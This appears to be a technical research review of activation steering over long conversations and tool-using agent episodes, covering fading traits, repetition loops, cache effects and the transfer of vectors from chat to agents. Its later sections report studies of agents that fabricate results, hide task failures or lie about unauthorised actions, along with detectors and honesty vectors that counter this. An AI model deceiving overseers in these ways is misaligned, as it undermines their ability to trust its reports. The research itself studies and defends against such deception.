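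These are the coherence scores on Llama-3.1-8B when the user argued for the same value, averaged over the ten turns. Scaled CAA is similar to the gated methods because it steers less strongly when a token's activation already points in the intended direction.

| Steered towards | System prompt | CAA | Scaled CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 92.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 |
| Security | 92.8 | 28.5 | 74.1 |
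| Universalism | 92.7 | 24.5 | 78.2 |
| Power | 92.7 | 84.8 | 93.0 |

Steering with CAA towards self-direction left the text nearly intact, but steering in the opposite direction, towards security, made the model loop until it reached the token limit. Adapting the steering strength helped considerably here but less on Qwen3-14B, where it raised coherence under security steering only from 25.0 to 46.3. Liscio and colleagues conclude that adapting the strength delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

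Pushing towards universalism broke the text on both Llama models, while pushing towards power broke it on Qwen. Teams normally use an honesty vector in only one direction, and that direction could leave the text coherent on one model but break it on another.

To track the trait, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads values from a model's activations. They ran it on the finished text with steering switched off, so that it wouldn't just detect the added vector. Power on Llama-3.1-8B is a fair test of fading because the text stayed coherent. All the methods moved the model towards power over the first three or four turns. The system prompt's effect then faded, and by turn 7 the model again leaned towards universalism, as it does without steering. Under CAA the model drifted back only towards neutral, so the steered trait faded somewhat, but less than the prompted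 one.

The probe is limited because the researchers trained it on separate pieces of text and did not check its readings of conversations against human judgments. But the drift under prompting agrees with the twenty-turn results, which came from a different measure.

### A story that runs for thousands of steps

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation for which a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, continued a sea story from its own output for up to 8,464 steps of up to 150 tokens each. The researchers built a vector from calm and stormy passages of Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, and changed its direction, layer and strength from step to step so that the story would follow the novella's rise and fall in intensity.

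This tests repeated control rather than holding one fixed vector. The model's context is also shorter than the number of steps suggests, because it includes only the most recent 10 to 100 passages.

Within those limits, the steering kept working. A method that picked a setting for each step without checking the result followed the intended intensity with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the order matches perfectly. The standard deviation was 0.02 across runs of 32 to 8,464 steps, so the correlation can't have been much lower in longer runs. With a per-step instruction in the prompt instead, the correlation was 0.36.

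The text fared worse. In the runs of 529 steps, a judge model marked 65% of passages under this method as degenerate, meaning that they were repetitive or garbled, left the story's world, or slipped into a chatbot's voice. A small model that reads only its own output degrades even without steering, and the unsteered model's rate was 50%, so steering accounts for 15 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues also compared steering into a storm with steering out of one. In continuations of Conrad's passages, steering easily turned a calm scene stormy, but a stormy scene was harder to calm. Both kinds of passage had an established register, so a general difficulty in steering a model out of one doesn't explain the difference. The comparison used single continuations and didn't test steering late in a long run. It is an open question whether steering a model toward honesty after thirty steps of deception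 would be easy, like making a calm scene stormy, or harder, like calming a stormy one.

Their experiment on recovery is more relevant to long runs. The researchers gave the model ten passages of context and varied how many were degenerate. When all ten were clean, 82% of the next passages were clean, and when all ten were degenerate, only 28% were. They then built a vector pointing away from degenerate text and applied it throughout. This raised the share of clean passages by 1.8 points, which they could not distinguish from no effect. Detecting and regenerating bad passages raised it by 14.6 points. Once degenerate text is in the context, more steering may help little, and discarding the bad text before the model reads it again works better.

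### How far the results reach

The turn-by-turn scores for honesty end at turn 5. Up to that point, honesty did not fade and the judge detected no loss of coherence, but uniform steering already made the text more repetitive than the gated methods did. At ten turns, uniform steering reduced coherence for compassion and, in one direction, for values. At twenty turns, text steered with even the best topic vector had become less fluent, though it stayed on topic. Under constant steering, degraded text looks like a more serious risk than a fading trait.

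*DIAL* (2026), however, describes a trained steering method that weakened over a conversation of ten AxBench requests, even though it acted on every token. From turn 2 to turn 10, its overall score was 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone, on a scale from 0 to 2. That score combines concept, relevance and fluency, so part of the drop may come from declining text quality. Adding unrelated earlier turns to half of the training requests kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 for the original version.

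The original version was trained only on single replies. Herbster and colleagues and Xenos and colleagues also chose their settings using single replies, then applied them to conversations. A coefficient that gives the best first reply may be too strong for the tenth, and no coefficient in these experiments was chosen for its results late in a conversation. A smaller coefficient may therefore avoid some of the decay, though it would weaken the trait somewhat in the early turns.

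Looping text is easy to detect automatically, as Wei and colleagues did when they rejected bad passages. A fading trait is harder to notice because the text stays fluent. If the trait is honesty, the agent would write a plausible report that omits a task failure. An experiment on longer episodes would need to score honesty and text quality separately at every step, since an average over the episode could hide a decline in either.

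## Why the effect of a fixed vector can build up or wear off

In the ten-turn compassion conversations, the text grew more repetitive even though the steering vector stayed the same size, so something must have carried over from earlier turns. Such effects could build up much further in an agent that works for forty steps. There are also reasons to expect a fixed vector's effect to weaken as an episode gets longer. The experiments in this section show what a fixed vector can do over a long run, but none of them steered honesty, and an honesty vector may behave differently.

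### One steered token

Suppose someone steers the migration agent at the output of layer 26 of 80. The script has just stopped at step 9, and the agent starts a note to itself with "The script". When the model processes "script", its residual stream at layer 26 receives the extra αv. Three things follow:

1. Layers 27 to 80 compute from the altered vector and store altered keys and values for "script". Layers 1 to 26 come before the addition and store what they would have stored anyway.
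2. The altered total after layer 80 changes the probabilities for the next word. The model may write "failed" where it would have written "ran", and "failed" joins the transcript.
3. When the model processes "failed", it receives αv again, and its upper layers read the altered keys and values of "script".

The effect of a steering vector seems to depend on the vector itself through many of the model's layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test on simple word tasks in which the researchers add a vector at one layer and subtract it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between have computed from it. The subtraction would change little if those layers had already made the effect self-sustaining. In all fourteen cases, seven on a Qwen model and seven on a Llama model, the subtraction removed the effect unless it came late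 in the network, from about layer 22 on Qwen and layer 18 on Llama.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studied steering vectors for reasoning, found that an early layer's vector shifted later layers in a direction nearly perpendicular to those layers' own vectors. When someone steers at several layers, as Góral and colleagues did, the shifts therefore probably don't add up in a single direction.

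### The cache route and the text route

Steering at one token can affect later tokens in two ways. It alters the keys and values stored in the cache, which the model attends to when it processes later tokens. It can also change the words the model writes, which then become part of its context. If someone switches steering off halfway through an episode, the altered words stay in the transcript, but the altered keys and values last only until the software rebuilds the cache, for instance after shortening the history.

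Re-encoding the transcript without steering would tell the two routes apart. An experimenter could save the transcript of a steered episode up to step 20, then let the model continue from it under four conditions. The table lists what can still influence the next token in each:

| | Cache from the steered run | Cache rebuilt without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on for new tokens | new push, cache, text | new push, text |
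| Steering off for new tokens | cache, text | text |

The words in the context are the same in all four cells, so any difference between the columns comes from the cache. Comparing the bottom right cell with an ordinary unsteered episode shows the effect of the text.

The effect through the cache may level off early. Attention gives each token a weighted average of earlier values, with weights that sum to 1. If steering shifts every stored value by about the same amount, the average shifts by that amount too, however many steered tokens there are. The effect also doesn't accumulate at the steered layer, layer 26. Steering doesn't directly change the keys and values stored in the layers below, so earlier steering can affect a new token at layer 26 only through the words already in the context. This argument is rough, because steering also changes which tokens the model attends to, and the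 layers above pass altered results on to one another. Herbster and colleagues found a constant reading along the steering direction, which fits the argument. But if they took that reading at the steered layer, it couldn't have detected a change in higher layers.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured how much steering affects later tokens through the cache, using a vector that makes a small reasoning model (Qwen3-1.7B) doubt its own mathematics less often. The method adds the vector only at paragraph breaks, but makes it large, as long as the residual vector it is added to. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers, about 1.9 million tokens, through the model twice with the same words, once with steering and once without. About 1% of the tokens came straight after a steered break, and steering changed their probability by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the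 cache. For those tokens, the median ratio between the probabilities with and without steering was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

The cache route therefore hardly matters for this way of steering. Uniform steering is a harder case because it alters the stored state of every token rather than one in a hundred. Vitenko also suggests that the edits may fail to accumulate because there are so few of them. The same two-pass test on a uniformly steered transcript would take little compute because it needs no new text.

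### Changing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that ordinary steering amplifies itself. A change at one layer spreads upwards through the later layers and forwards into later tokens, and because the model receives a new push at every token, small changes can compound into "oversteering". Their alternative is a single change. The model first processes the prompt as usual. The software then edits the stored key and value of one token, normally the last of the prompt, at every layer:

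K′ = K + cₖSₖ and V′ = V + cᵥSᵥ

Sₖ and Sᵥ are average differences between prompts whose worked examples include reasoning and prompts whose examples give only answers, and cₖ and cᵥ set the strength. The model has already computed the stored vectors being changed and won't transform them again, so a change at one layer can't feed into the stored vectors of the next. The model then writes its answer with no further intervention.

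The trait was step-by-step reasoning, tested on six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Cache steering scored higher than contrastive activation addition in 19 of the 24 comparisons, but in only three of the six on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy on science questions was 74.3% without steering, 74.2% with contrastive activation addition and 79.3% with cache steering.

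Belitsky and colleagues offer only an intuition that ordinary steering amplifies itself over time. Their results don't show this, because they did not measure how the effect changes during an answer. In their main comparison, ordinary steering never lowered accuracy by more than about four points, so there was no collapse for amplification to explain. The answers were also short, averaging between 225 and 329 tokens under cache steering, which is perhaps one or two steps of an agent episode.

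In one of their side experiments, a single edit was enough to start a loop. The researchers used vectors to give a 360-million-parameter model different styles of reasoning. With the vector for stating a strategy and then carrying it out, half of the answers repeated the label "Strategy:" over and over. They attributed this to too high a coefficient, but the result still shows that text can break down without a new edit at every token.

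The method does not specify which prefill the edit should follow in an agent episode. After forty steps, an edit to the last token of the first prompt is one altered cache entry among tens of thousands, and it disappears if the software rebuilds the cache. Editing again after every tool result would be the kind of repeated intervention the method was meant to avoid.

### How a repetition loop sustains itself

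Once text starts to repeat, it can keep repeating without any steering. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens in unsteered models. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that look up earlier tokens, lock onto the last stretch of text. The model then writes that stretch again, which gives the heads another copy to lock onto.

The way models encode position helps keep the loop stable. In the models studied, how strongly one token attends to another depends on the contents of the two tokens and the distance between them, not on where they stand in the text. Suppose a phrase of five tokens is repeating. Token 100 then has nearly the same content as token 95, and token 98 nearly the same as token 93. Both pairs are two tokens apart, so token 100 attends to token 98 just as token 95 attended to token 93. Because the attention and the contents nearly match, the model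 produces nearly the same output and writes the same next word.

Xu and colleagues built prompts to cause such loops and let two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, write up to 2,500 tokens. With an ordinary cache, between 93.5% and 100% of runs ended in a loop. A popular way to save memory is to keep the tokens that have received the most attention and discard the rest. This made loops slightly more frequent on prompts where the rate could still rise, as one would expect, since the repeated tokens in a loop receive most of the attention. When the researchers detected a loop and deleted the repeated stretch from the cache, the rate fell to between 1.3% and 2.7%. When they deleted parts of the cache continually, without waiting for a loop, the rate was 79.8%.

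This is the text route even though the deletions take place in the cache, because the models were not steered and their cache holds exactly what re-encoding the transcript would produce. Steering would only have to start the repetition, and the repeated words would then keep it going. This may have happened in the compassion conversations. It also fits the result from the *Typhoon* installation, where discarding bad passages worked but steering away from them did not.

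However, this explanation fits the compassion conversations only loosely. The share of repeated four-word sequences in them reached about 18%, whereas Xu and colleagues count a run as a loop only if its distinct tokens make up at most a fifth of the tokens it writes. Their larger models also took longer to start looping than the small ones, and their argument for why the loop is stable is partly a sketch. In an agent episode, tool results keep adding text that the model did not write, which may interrupt a loop of words. They would be less likely to interrupt an agent that repeats the same failing call and gets the same error message back.

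### How a fixed push gets diluted

A steering vector added with the same coefficient throughout an episode would have less effect later if the residual vectors at the steered layer were longer by then. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before computing from it, so the steering vector's effect depends on its length relative to the rest of the residual vector. A steering vector of length 4 is 10% as long as a residual vector of length 40, but only about 7% as long as one of length 60. None of these studies reports whether residual vectors are longer late in an episode.

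Vitenko's method avoids the problem by scaling each push to the length of the token's own residual vector. In a test on 120 mathematics questions, Vitenko steered at every paragraph break and counted how many paragraphs began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". Without steering, the share was 16% in the first five paragraphs and roughly 40 to 47% after that. With steering, it never exceeded 0.5% and was still 0% in paragraphs 31 to 50. A random vector of the same length left the share close to its usual level, so the effect depended on the direction of the push and not just its size. The count may have missed some doubt, because it covers only English expressions and the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers on harder problems.

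Tool results can also dilute steering if only the tokens that the model generates are steered, because everything the tools return enters the context unsteered. In a chat with 50-token questions and 300-token answers, 86% of the new text is steered. For an agent that writes 200 tokens per step and gets 1,800 back from its tools, the share is 10%, and it falls further if the logs get longer. In an experiment on another trait, described in a later section, steering a tool-using agent only during decoding had no detectable effect. Steering all tokens avoids this dilution, but it also changes how the model reads every log and file.

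In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how the effect of steering faded as the context grew. They steered the queries, the vectors each token uses to look up the keys of earlier tokens, to make Llama-3.1-8B put its whole reply in quotation marks. The model had to find a fact hidden in a long prompt and report it in that format.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Used the format, steered | Found the fact, steered | Found the fact, unsteered |
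|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 65.5% | 89.1% | 99.8% |
| 16,000 | 36.4% | 72.6% | 97.8% |

The trait faded while the damage grew, so an honesty vector could do its full damage to an agent's performance while adding very little honesty. Luo and colleagues explain that steering moves attention away from the small number of tokens a model normally relies on and toward the many others. When they removed the part of the vector most responsible for this, the model still used the format 71.6% of the time at 16,000 tokens and found the fact 88.2% of the time.

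The experiments tested one model and one trait, in single replies to long prompts. The explanation also doesn't directly apply to honesty steering, because adding a vector to the residual stream changes keys, values and the rest of the computation as well as queries.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a steering coefficient that starts high and shrinks as the model writes, because constant steering causes problems in multi-step reasoning. That may suit a trait that mainly needs to be established early. For the migration agent, the steering would weaken too soon, because the report that most needs to be honest comes at step 40.

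### Models that correct themselves

A model may also counteract the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday things, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took the topic directions from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. They set the strength of each direction so that the model's first attempt at an answer averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance, and they applied the steering at every generated token.

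In one run, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge model gave the first attempt 0 points and the second 75. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and about half of the restarts improved on the first attempt, so it corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers.

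They then gave the beginnings of these off-topic answers to an unsteered Llama to continue, which is equivalent to re-encoding a transcript without steering. In the matched comparison, the unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and the steered model in 2 to 3%. The unsteered model's corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, against about 50% for the steered model. Reading the off-topic words is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. Here the model's reading of the earlier text weakens the effect of steering, whereas in a repetition loop it makes the damage worse.

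The text of a correction also helps the model stay on topic afterwards. Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from scratch, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 when it continued after its own correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic text in the context explains about half of the improvement, but they do not determine what causes the rest.

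A self-correction rate of 3.8% is too low to cancel a vector's average effect on a single answer. An agent has more chances to correct itself because it writes something at every step and rereads it later. The rate also depends on the prompt. When told to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and corrected itself successfully in 14.8%. People often tell agents to check their own work, which might have a similar effect.

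McKenzie and colleagues name honesty steering as an open question. An honest answer is usually on topic, so it may give the model nothing to correct. But if the agent's instructions told it to play down failures, admitting one would conflict with them, as a list of body positions conflicts with a question about probability, and the model might take the admission back.

### Small losses over many steps

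Steering can also harm an agent's performance more in a long episode even if its effect on each step stays the same. If 99% of the agent's tool calls are valid and each step has one call, the chance of 50 valid calls in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. If steering lowers the rate to 97%, the chance falls to 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. A test of single calls might easily miss the two-point drop that causes this 39-point drop over the episode.

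This calculation assumes that calls fail independently, but real failures often cluster. Suppose one episode in ten involves an awkward tool, 30% of calls fail in those episodes, and none fail in the rest. The average success rate per call is still 97%, but 90% of episodes have no errors.

Retries weaken the link between failed calls and failed tasks even further. When a call fails with an error message, the agent can try again. If the second attempt is independent of the first and as likely to succeed, a step fails only when both attempts do. A success rate of 97% per call then gives 99.91% per step, and 96% of 50-step episodes finish without a failed step. At 99% per call, 99.5% of episodes do, so the gap between the two rates shrinks from 39 points to about four.

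But an agent needs a signal that something went wrong before it retries. A valid command that deletes the wrong records returns no error, so the first calculation is more accurate for such mistakes. A second attempt may also repeat the mistake, especially if the steering vector caused it.

### The decline of unsteered agents

Agents get worse over long tasks without any steering. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine unsteered models on artificial tasks whose length could be set exactly. In the one task that used tools, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, calling a tool at each link to learn where the next one was. These are the success rates of three of the larger models:

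| Links in the chain | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

All the rates are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, so small differences mean little. But the drop between 2 and 16 links is far too large to be chance. None of the nine models is among today's strongest, and stronger ones should get further before they decline.

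Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the length of the context causes the decline, using three other tasks, such as tracking account balances. In the ordinary version, the model received one operation per turn and kept the whole history. A second version had as many turns but a shortened history, and a third gave all the operations in a single turn. With the shortened history, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 for each doubling of the number of operations, compared with 0.44 in the ordinary version. Shortening the history should have slowed the decline if long contexts were the problem. With everything in a single turn, the log-odds fell by 0.40 per doubling, which Mittal could not distinguish from the ordinary version.

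Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline. The evidence for ruling out context length is weaker than it looks, because shortening the history also removed the model's own earlier work, and that loss could have lowered success. The single-turn version supports the conclusion better, since success fell about as fast without any back-and-forth.

The study also shows how far real agents depart from the simple multiplication above. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, so later steps were more likely to fail than earlier ones. (Mittal's projections for longer tasks are unreliable. The paper puts success at 42% over 8 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.)

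Anyone measuring how much steering harms performance has to account for this decline. Suppose a steered Llama-3.3-70B completed every 2-link chain but only half of the 8-link chains. The unsteered model already fails a third of the 8-link chains, so steering would account for only about 17 percentage points of the 50% failure rate. If steps are independent and equally reliable, steering would have lowered the reliability of each step from about 95% to 92%.

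Task length also determines whether harm from steering can be detected. At 16 links, the unsteered Llama fails every time, so even a very harmful vector would appear harmless. At 2 links it always succeeds, and the task may be too easy to reveal a small loss. For this model and task, a small loss could show up only in chains of about 4 to 8 links. To find out whether the harm builds up or wears off, an experimenter would have to compare steered and unsteered reliability at each step of chains in that range. A gap that widened from early steps to late ones would suggest that the harm builds up, while a narrowing gap would suggest that it wears off.

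## Moving a vector from chat to a tool-using agent

Most steering vectors come from short exchanges, and researchers usually choose the coefficient there too. An agent's prompt is different from the start because it lists tools and prescribes a format for using them. In a preprint first posted on 10 July 2026, Lucas Pinto measured how moving a vector from chat to an agent changes its effect. Pinto steered refusal (how often a model declines a request) in both directions, and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). The results show what can happen to a vector in an agent, but they don't establish what happens to honesty because Pinto didn't test an honesty vector.

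### The same request in two settings

Each model receives an identically worded request twice, once as an ordinary chat message and once inside a ReAct prompt. ReAct is a common agent format in which the model writes a thought, then an action such as a tool call, then reads an observation, and repeats. The tools are dummies that always return the same values. The agent format adds a fixed number of tokens, 144 on most of the models.

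The match between the two settings has one flaw, which is that only the chat prompt included an instruction to comply. A difference between the settings could therefore come partly from that instruction. Pinto tested the instruction's effect on one model at one coefficient and could not distinguish it from zero.

As a control, Pinto steered with at least five random vectors of the same length at every coefficient in both settings. In the first version of the preprint, Pinto subtracts the random vectors' effect from the real vector's effect.

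At every turn, the software also reprocesses the whole transcript with steering on, so it applies the same steering to the request, the tool results and the model's earlier words. Because steering stays on, this setup can't separate the cache route from the text route. With a constant vector, a correctly kept cache should hold the same values as a rebuilt one. Pinto later compared kept and rebuilt caches, with 7,400 runs of each, but one condition had lost one of its 200 requests. A rule set in advance required identical sets of requests, so Pinto left the main questions unscored.

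The episodes lasted only a few turns and used dummy tools, so the experiment can show whether a trait carries over to an agent, but not how much steering lowers task success.

### Same strength inside the model, different behaviour

Pinto first checked whether the vector still reached the late layers by measuring how far steering moved the residual stream along the vector's direction. In the agent, this shift was 0.83 to 1.16 times as large as in chat.

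The most detailed measurements come from Qwen2.5-7B, steered at layer 20 with a vector (apparently the sycophancy vector) that affected behaviour less in the agent than in chat. At that layer the shift was 0.233 in chat and 0.244 in the agent. By the last layer it had shrunk to 0.086 and 0.092, so the later layers reduced it by about the same proportion in both settings. A random vector of the same length produced a shift of only 0.001.

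At least for a few turns, tool results did not dilute the fixed vector's effect in these readings when the software steered every token. The shift dipped by 0.009 at each tool result but recovered during the model's next thought, and it stayed level or rose slightly over successive turns.

The effect on behaviour was much less consistent. For each model, Pinto plotted a dose-response curve in each setting and divided the area under the agent curve by the area under the chat curve, excluding coefficients where the effect had hit its limit. A ratio of 1 means steering changed refusals equally in both settings.

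| Model | Agent effect relative to chat |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.24 |
| Starling-7B | 1.14 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.43 |

Pinto classed the steering effect as clearly stronger in the agent than in chat only for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, and as clearly weaker only for Yi. Three other models had no usable ratio. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, already refused 97.5% of the requests in chat, which left almost no room for an increase.

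The effect of the agent format depended on the trait as well as the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the format strengthened the effect of the refusal vector and weakened that of the sycophancy vector. A ratio measured for refusal is therefore a poor guide to an honesty vector, even on the same model.

### The format changes the effect before any tool result arrives

Pinto added the components of the agent prompt one at a time to find the source of the change, using Qwen2.5-7B and a vector that lowers refusals. Going from plain chat to the full agent raised the ratio by 0.36. Adding the thought-action-observation format alone raised it by 0.375. The role line, tool descriptions and tool results each had an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

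A second experiment kept the full agent prompt but steered only part of each run. Steering up to the first tool result reproduced 88% of the full agent gain, while steering only after that result reproduced none of it.

If this holds more widely, a researcher could detect much of the change by testing a vector on a single turn in the agent's format, which takes far less compute than running whole episodes. But refusal may be unusually suited to such a test because the request is in the prompt from the start. The migration agent has no failure to be honest about until a tool result reveals one at step 9, so steering after the first tool result could matter much more for honesty than it did for refusal.

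### Why a single ratio misleads

Pinto's revision of the preprint rejects the ratio as a summary, because its value depends on the coefficient at which someone reads it. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B show how large the problem is. Effects are changes in the refusal rate, in percentage points:

| Vector | Coefficient | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers refusals | 8 | 12.3 | 31.3 | 2.54 |
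| Lowers refusals | 16 | 33.0 | 48.0 | 1.45 |
| Lowers refusals | 32 | 64.3 | 59.3 | 0.92 |
| Raises refusals | 24 | 25.2 | 92.5 | 3.67 |
| Raises refusals | 32 | 73.0 | 96.9 | 1.33 |

At 8, the first vector's effect is more than twice as large in the agent format as in chat, but at 32 the vector looks slightly weaker in the agent. Testing only at 8 would therefore be misleading.

The revision compares the two curves by their EC50 instead. This is a term from pharmacology for the dose that produces half of the maximum effect, and here the dose is the steering coefficient. An S-shaped dose-response curve can be written as

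effect = ceiling × αⁿ / (αⁿ + EC50ⁿ)

where n, the Hill exponent, sets how steeply the effect rises. Take two invented curves with the same ceiling and with n = 4. The EC50 is 3 in chat and 4 in the agent, so the agent needs a third more steering to get half of the effect.

| Coefficient | Chat effect (share of ceiling) | Agent effect (share of ceiling) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 6% | 0.36 |
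| 4 | 76% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 0.96 |

In every row, the agent's curve is the chat curve stretched along the coefficient axis. The agent-to-chat ratio still ranges from 0.36 to nearly 1, because the agent's curve is far below the chat curve at small coefficients, while at large coefficients both curves level off at the same ceiling.

If the two curves have the same ceiling and steepness, this ratio can approach 1 but never cross it. If the agent's ceiling were 20% higher than chat's, the three ratios would be 0.43, 0.79 and 1.15. If the ceilings matched but the agent's exponent were 8, the ratio would pass 1 at a coefficient of about 5.3.

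The value for the refusal-lowering vector on Qwen2.5-7B probably crosses 1 because refusals could fall further in chat than in the agent. Without steering, the model refused 72% of requests in chat and 61% in the agent. The agent responded at smaller coefficients but reached its limit earlier.

### Shifts in both directions

For the revision, Pinto ran new tests on six models, with about 200 requests for each vector. The vectors raised refusals on some models and lowered them on others, for eight cases in all. Each curve had at least five coefficients spanning at least a fourfold range. Pinto counted a response as a refusal only if it was coherent, so that garbled text would not be mistaken for a change in attitude. The table gives the six cases that Pinto used for the main conclusions.

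| Model | Vector | EC50 in agent minus EC50 in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raises refusals | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Raises refusals | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Raises refusals | −12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lowers refusals | −10.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Lowers refusals | −5.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Raises refusals | −886 |

The unit of the coefficient differs between models, so only the signs are comparable. For example, Gemma's large figure is about 22% of the typical length of its residual vectors, while Llama's is about 8%. A negative number means that the agent needed less steering than the chat model, which was clearly so in four cases. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear shift, and Llama needed a coefficient about 21% higher in the agent.

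The evidence that shifts go both ways therefore comes only from Llama, and it is not very strong. The result is statistically clear when the analysis includes every coefficient tested. Under a stricter rule that drops the highest coefficients, the estimate stays positive but its interval just includes zero.

Pinto tested some simpler explanations. Residual vectors were 9 to 14% shorter in the agent prompt than in chat, but this can't explain the Llama result because it would make a steering vector of fixed size relatively stronger in every agent. Another possibility was that vectors extracted from chat prompts might not suit an agent. In a smaller test on one model, vectors extracted from agent prompts showed a shift in the same direction, and the shift was even larger for the refusal-raising vector. Developers may therefore still need to measure an honesty vector's effect in the agent, even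 if they build it from agent transcripts.

Pinto tried to predict the shift in advance with a quick measurement that requires no text generation. It ranked the first four and then five models perfectly, but a perfect ranking of so few models is easy to get by chance. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto recorded a prediction that it would need more steering in the agent than in chat, and by a larger relative margin than Llama, but it needed much less.

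The remaining two cases failed a validity check on the fitted curve. One was OLMo-2-7B with a vector that raises refusals. The agent's coherent refusals fell from 23% at a coefficient of 30 to 1% at 43, because hardly any coherent text was left. In chat, none of the 200 responses at 43 was coherent. The agent's EC50 was about 20 units above the chat value according to the fitted curve, but 3.6 units below it when read directly from the data points. Pinto excluded the case from the conclusions but still published it. Without measuring coherence, a researcher could have mistaken that collapse for the vector ceasing to work at high strength.

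In the six included cases, Pinto could establish that the EC50 was safely below the coefficient at which half of the responses lost coherence for 9 of the 10 curves where coherence was compared. Coherence could still fall substantially at the EC50, and the agent format itself broke down at high coefficients.

### Honesty steering inside an agent's task

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, steered honesty in a tool-using agent built on Qwen3-14B. They extracted their vector from agent episodes, so they didn't have to move it from chat to an agent. Their tasks contain an obstacle, such as a broken tool, a missing download tool or a file that doesn't exist. The agent can report the problem, or it can guess, fabricate a file or use the wrong source and present the task as done. The prompt contains no instruction to deceive. This setup is much closer to the migration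 agent's situation than a system prompt that asks the model to hide a failure.

The researchers collected 1,500 episodes for training, half honest and half deceptive, and another 500 for testing. In each episode they marked the decisive step, the first one that revealed whether the agent would be honest. They trained a detector on the model's activations from the steps before the decisive one. The detector averages the activations over the tokens the agent wrote at each step, then averages those values over the steps so far. It compares the result with stored averages from honest and deceptive episodes.

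Just before the decisive step, the detector scored a deceptive episode higher than an honest one 89.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the last seven steps removed, the figure was 90.4%, but this includes only episodes with more than seven earlier steps, so it doesn't show that the signal is as strong that early in every task. At the start of an episode, the figure was 51.2%, hardly better than guessing, and it rose to 80.0% after ten steps.

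Steering begins only if the detector flags the episode as likely to become deceptive. The software then adds the vector at every layer to the newest token as the agent writes, and leaves the earlier context unchanged. To make this vector, the researchers used contrastive activation addition to build one for each type of task, then averaged them so that no type dominated.

At the best coefficient, 2.0, steering only the generated tokens turned 56.0% of the selected deceptive episodes into honest ones. In the single-reply tests of Herbster and colleagues, limiting steering to those tokens removed most of its benefit. The results may differ partly because the agent here was not instructed to deceive, so steering had no such instruction to weaken. Some deceptive episodes may also turn honest when the agent tries again without steering, so the vector may not account for all of the 56.0%.

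At a coefficient of 2.5, more episodes ended in invalid outcomes. That coefficient is 25% higher than 2.0, a difference about as large as Llama's shift between chat and agent in Pinto's refusal tests. If an honesty vector shifted by a similar amount, a coefficient that worked well in chat could be too strong or too weak in an agent.

The 56.0% does not measure how much steering reduces task success, because an honest agent in these tasks has to report that it could not do what the user asked. Measuring that would require tasks the agent can finish, and a count of how often the detector turns steering on when the agent would have been honest anyway. Even a long episode may contain only a short steered stretch, because steering can start partway through and the agent may reach the decisive step soon afterwards.

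### Steering only the final report

*The Agent Knew* (2026) tests a narrower intervention with a better control. The researchers took episodes in which agents could act without authorisation and then lie about it, and regenerated the agents' reports under steering without changing their earlier actions. On 196 new episodes, steering towards honesty from the 17th generated token reduced the share of false reports from 77% to 52%. Steering removed a lie in 47 cases and turned an acceptable report into a lie in 11. In the comparison with a random direction, the share of false reports was 75% with the random direction and 49% with the honesty direction, so the improvement came from the honesty direction and not from the disturbance caused by steering.

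Steering only the reasoning that preceded the report worked about as well, reducing lies from 79% to 56%. Steering only the report itself made the text collapse into repetition. If the result holds on other models, it suggests steering the migration agent's thinking at step 40 but not its final message. This would also leave the tool calls in the first 39 steps unaffected, though it couldn't prevent a deceptive action during those steps.

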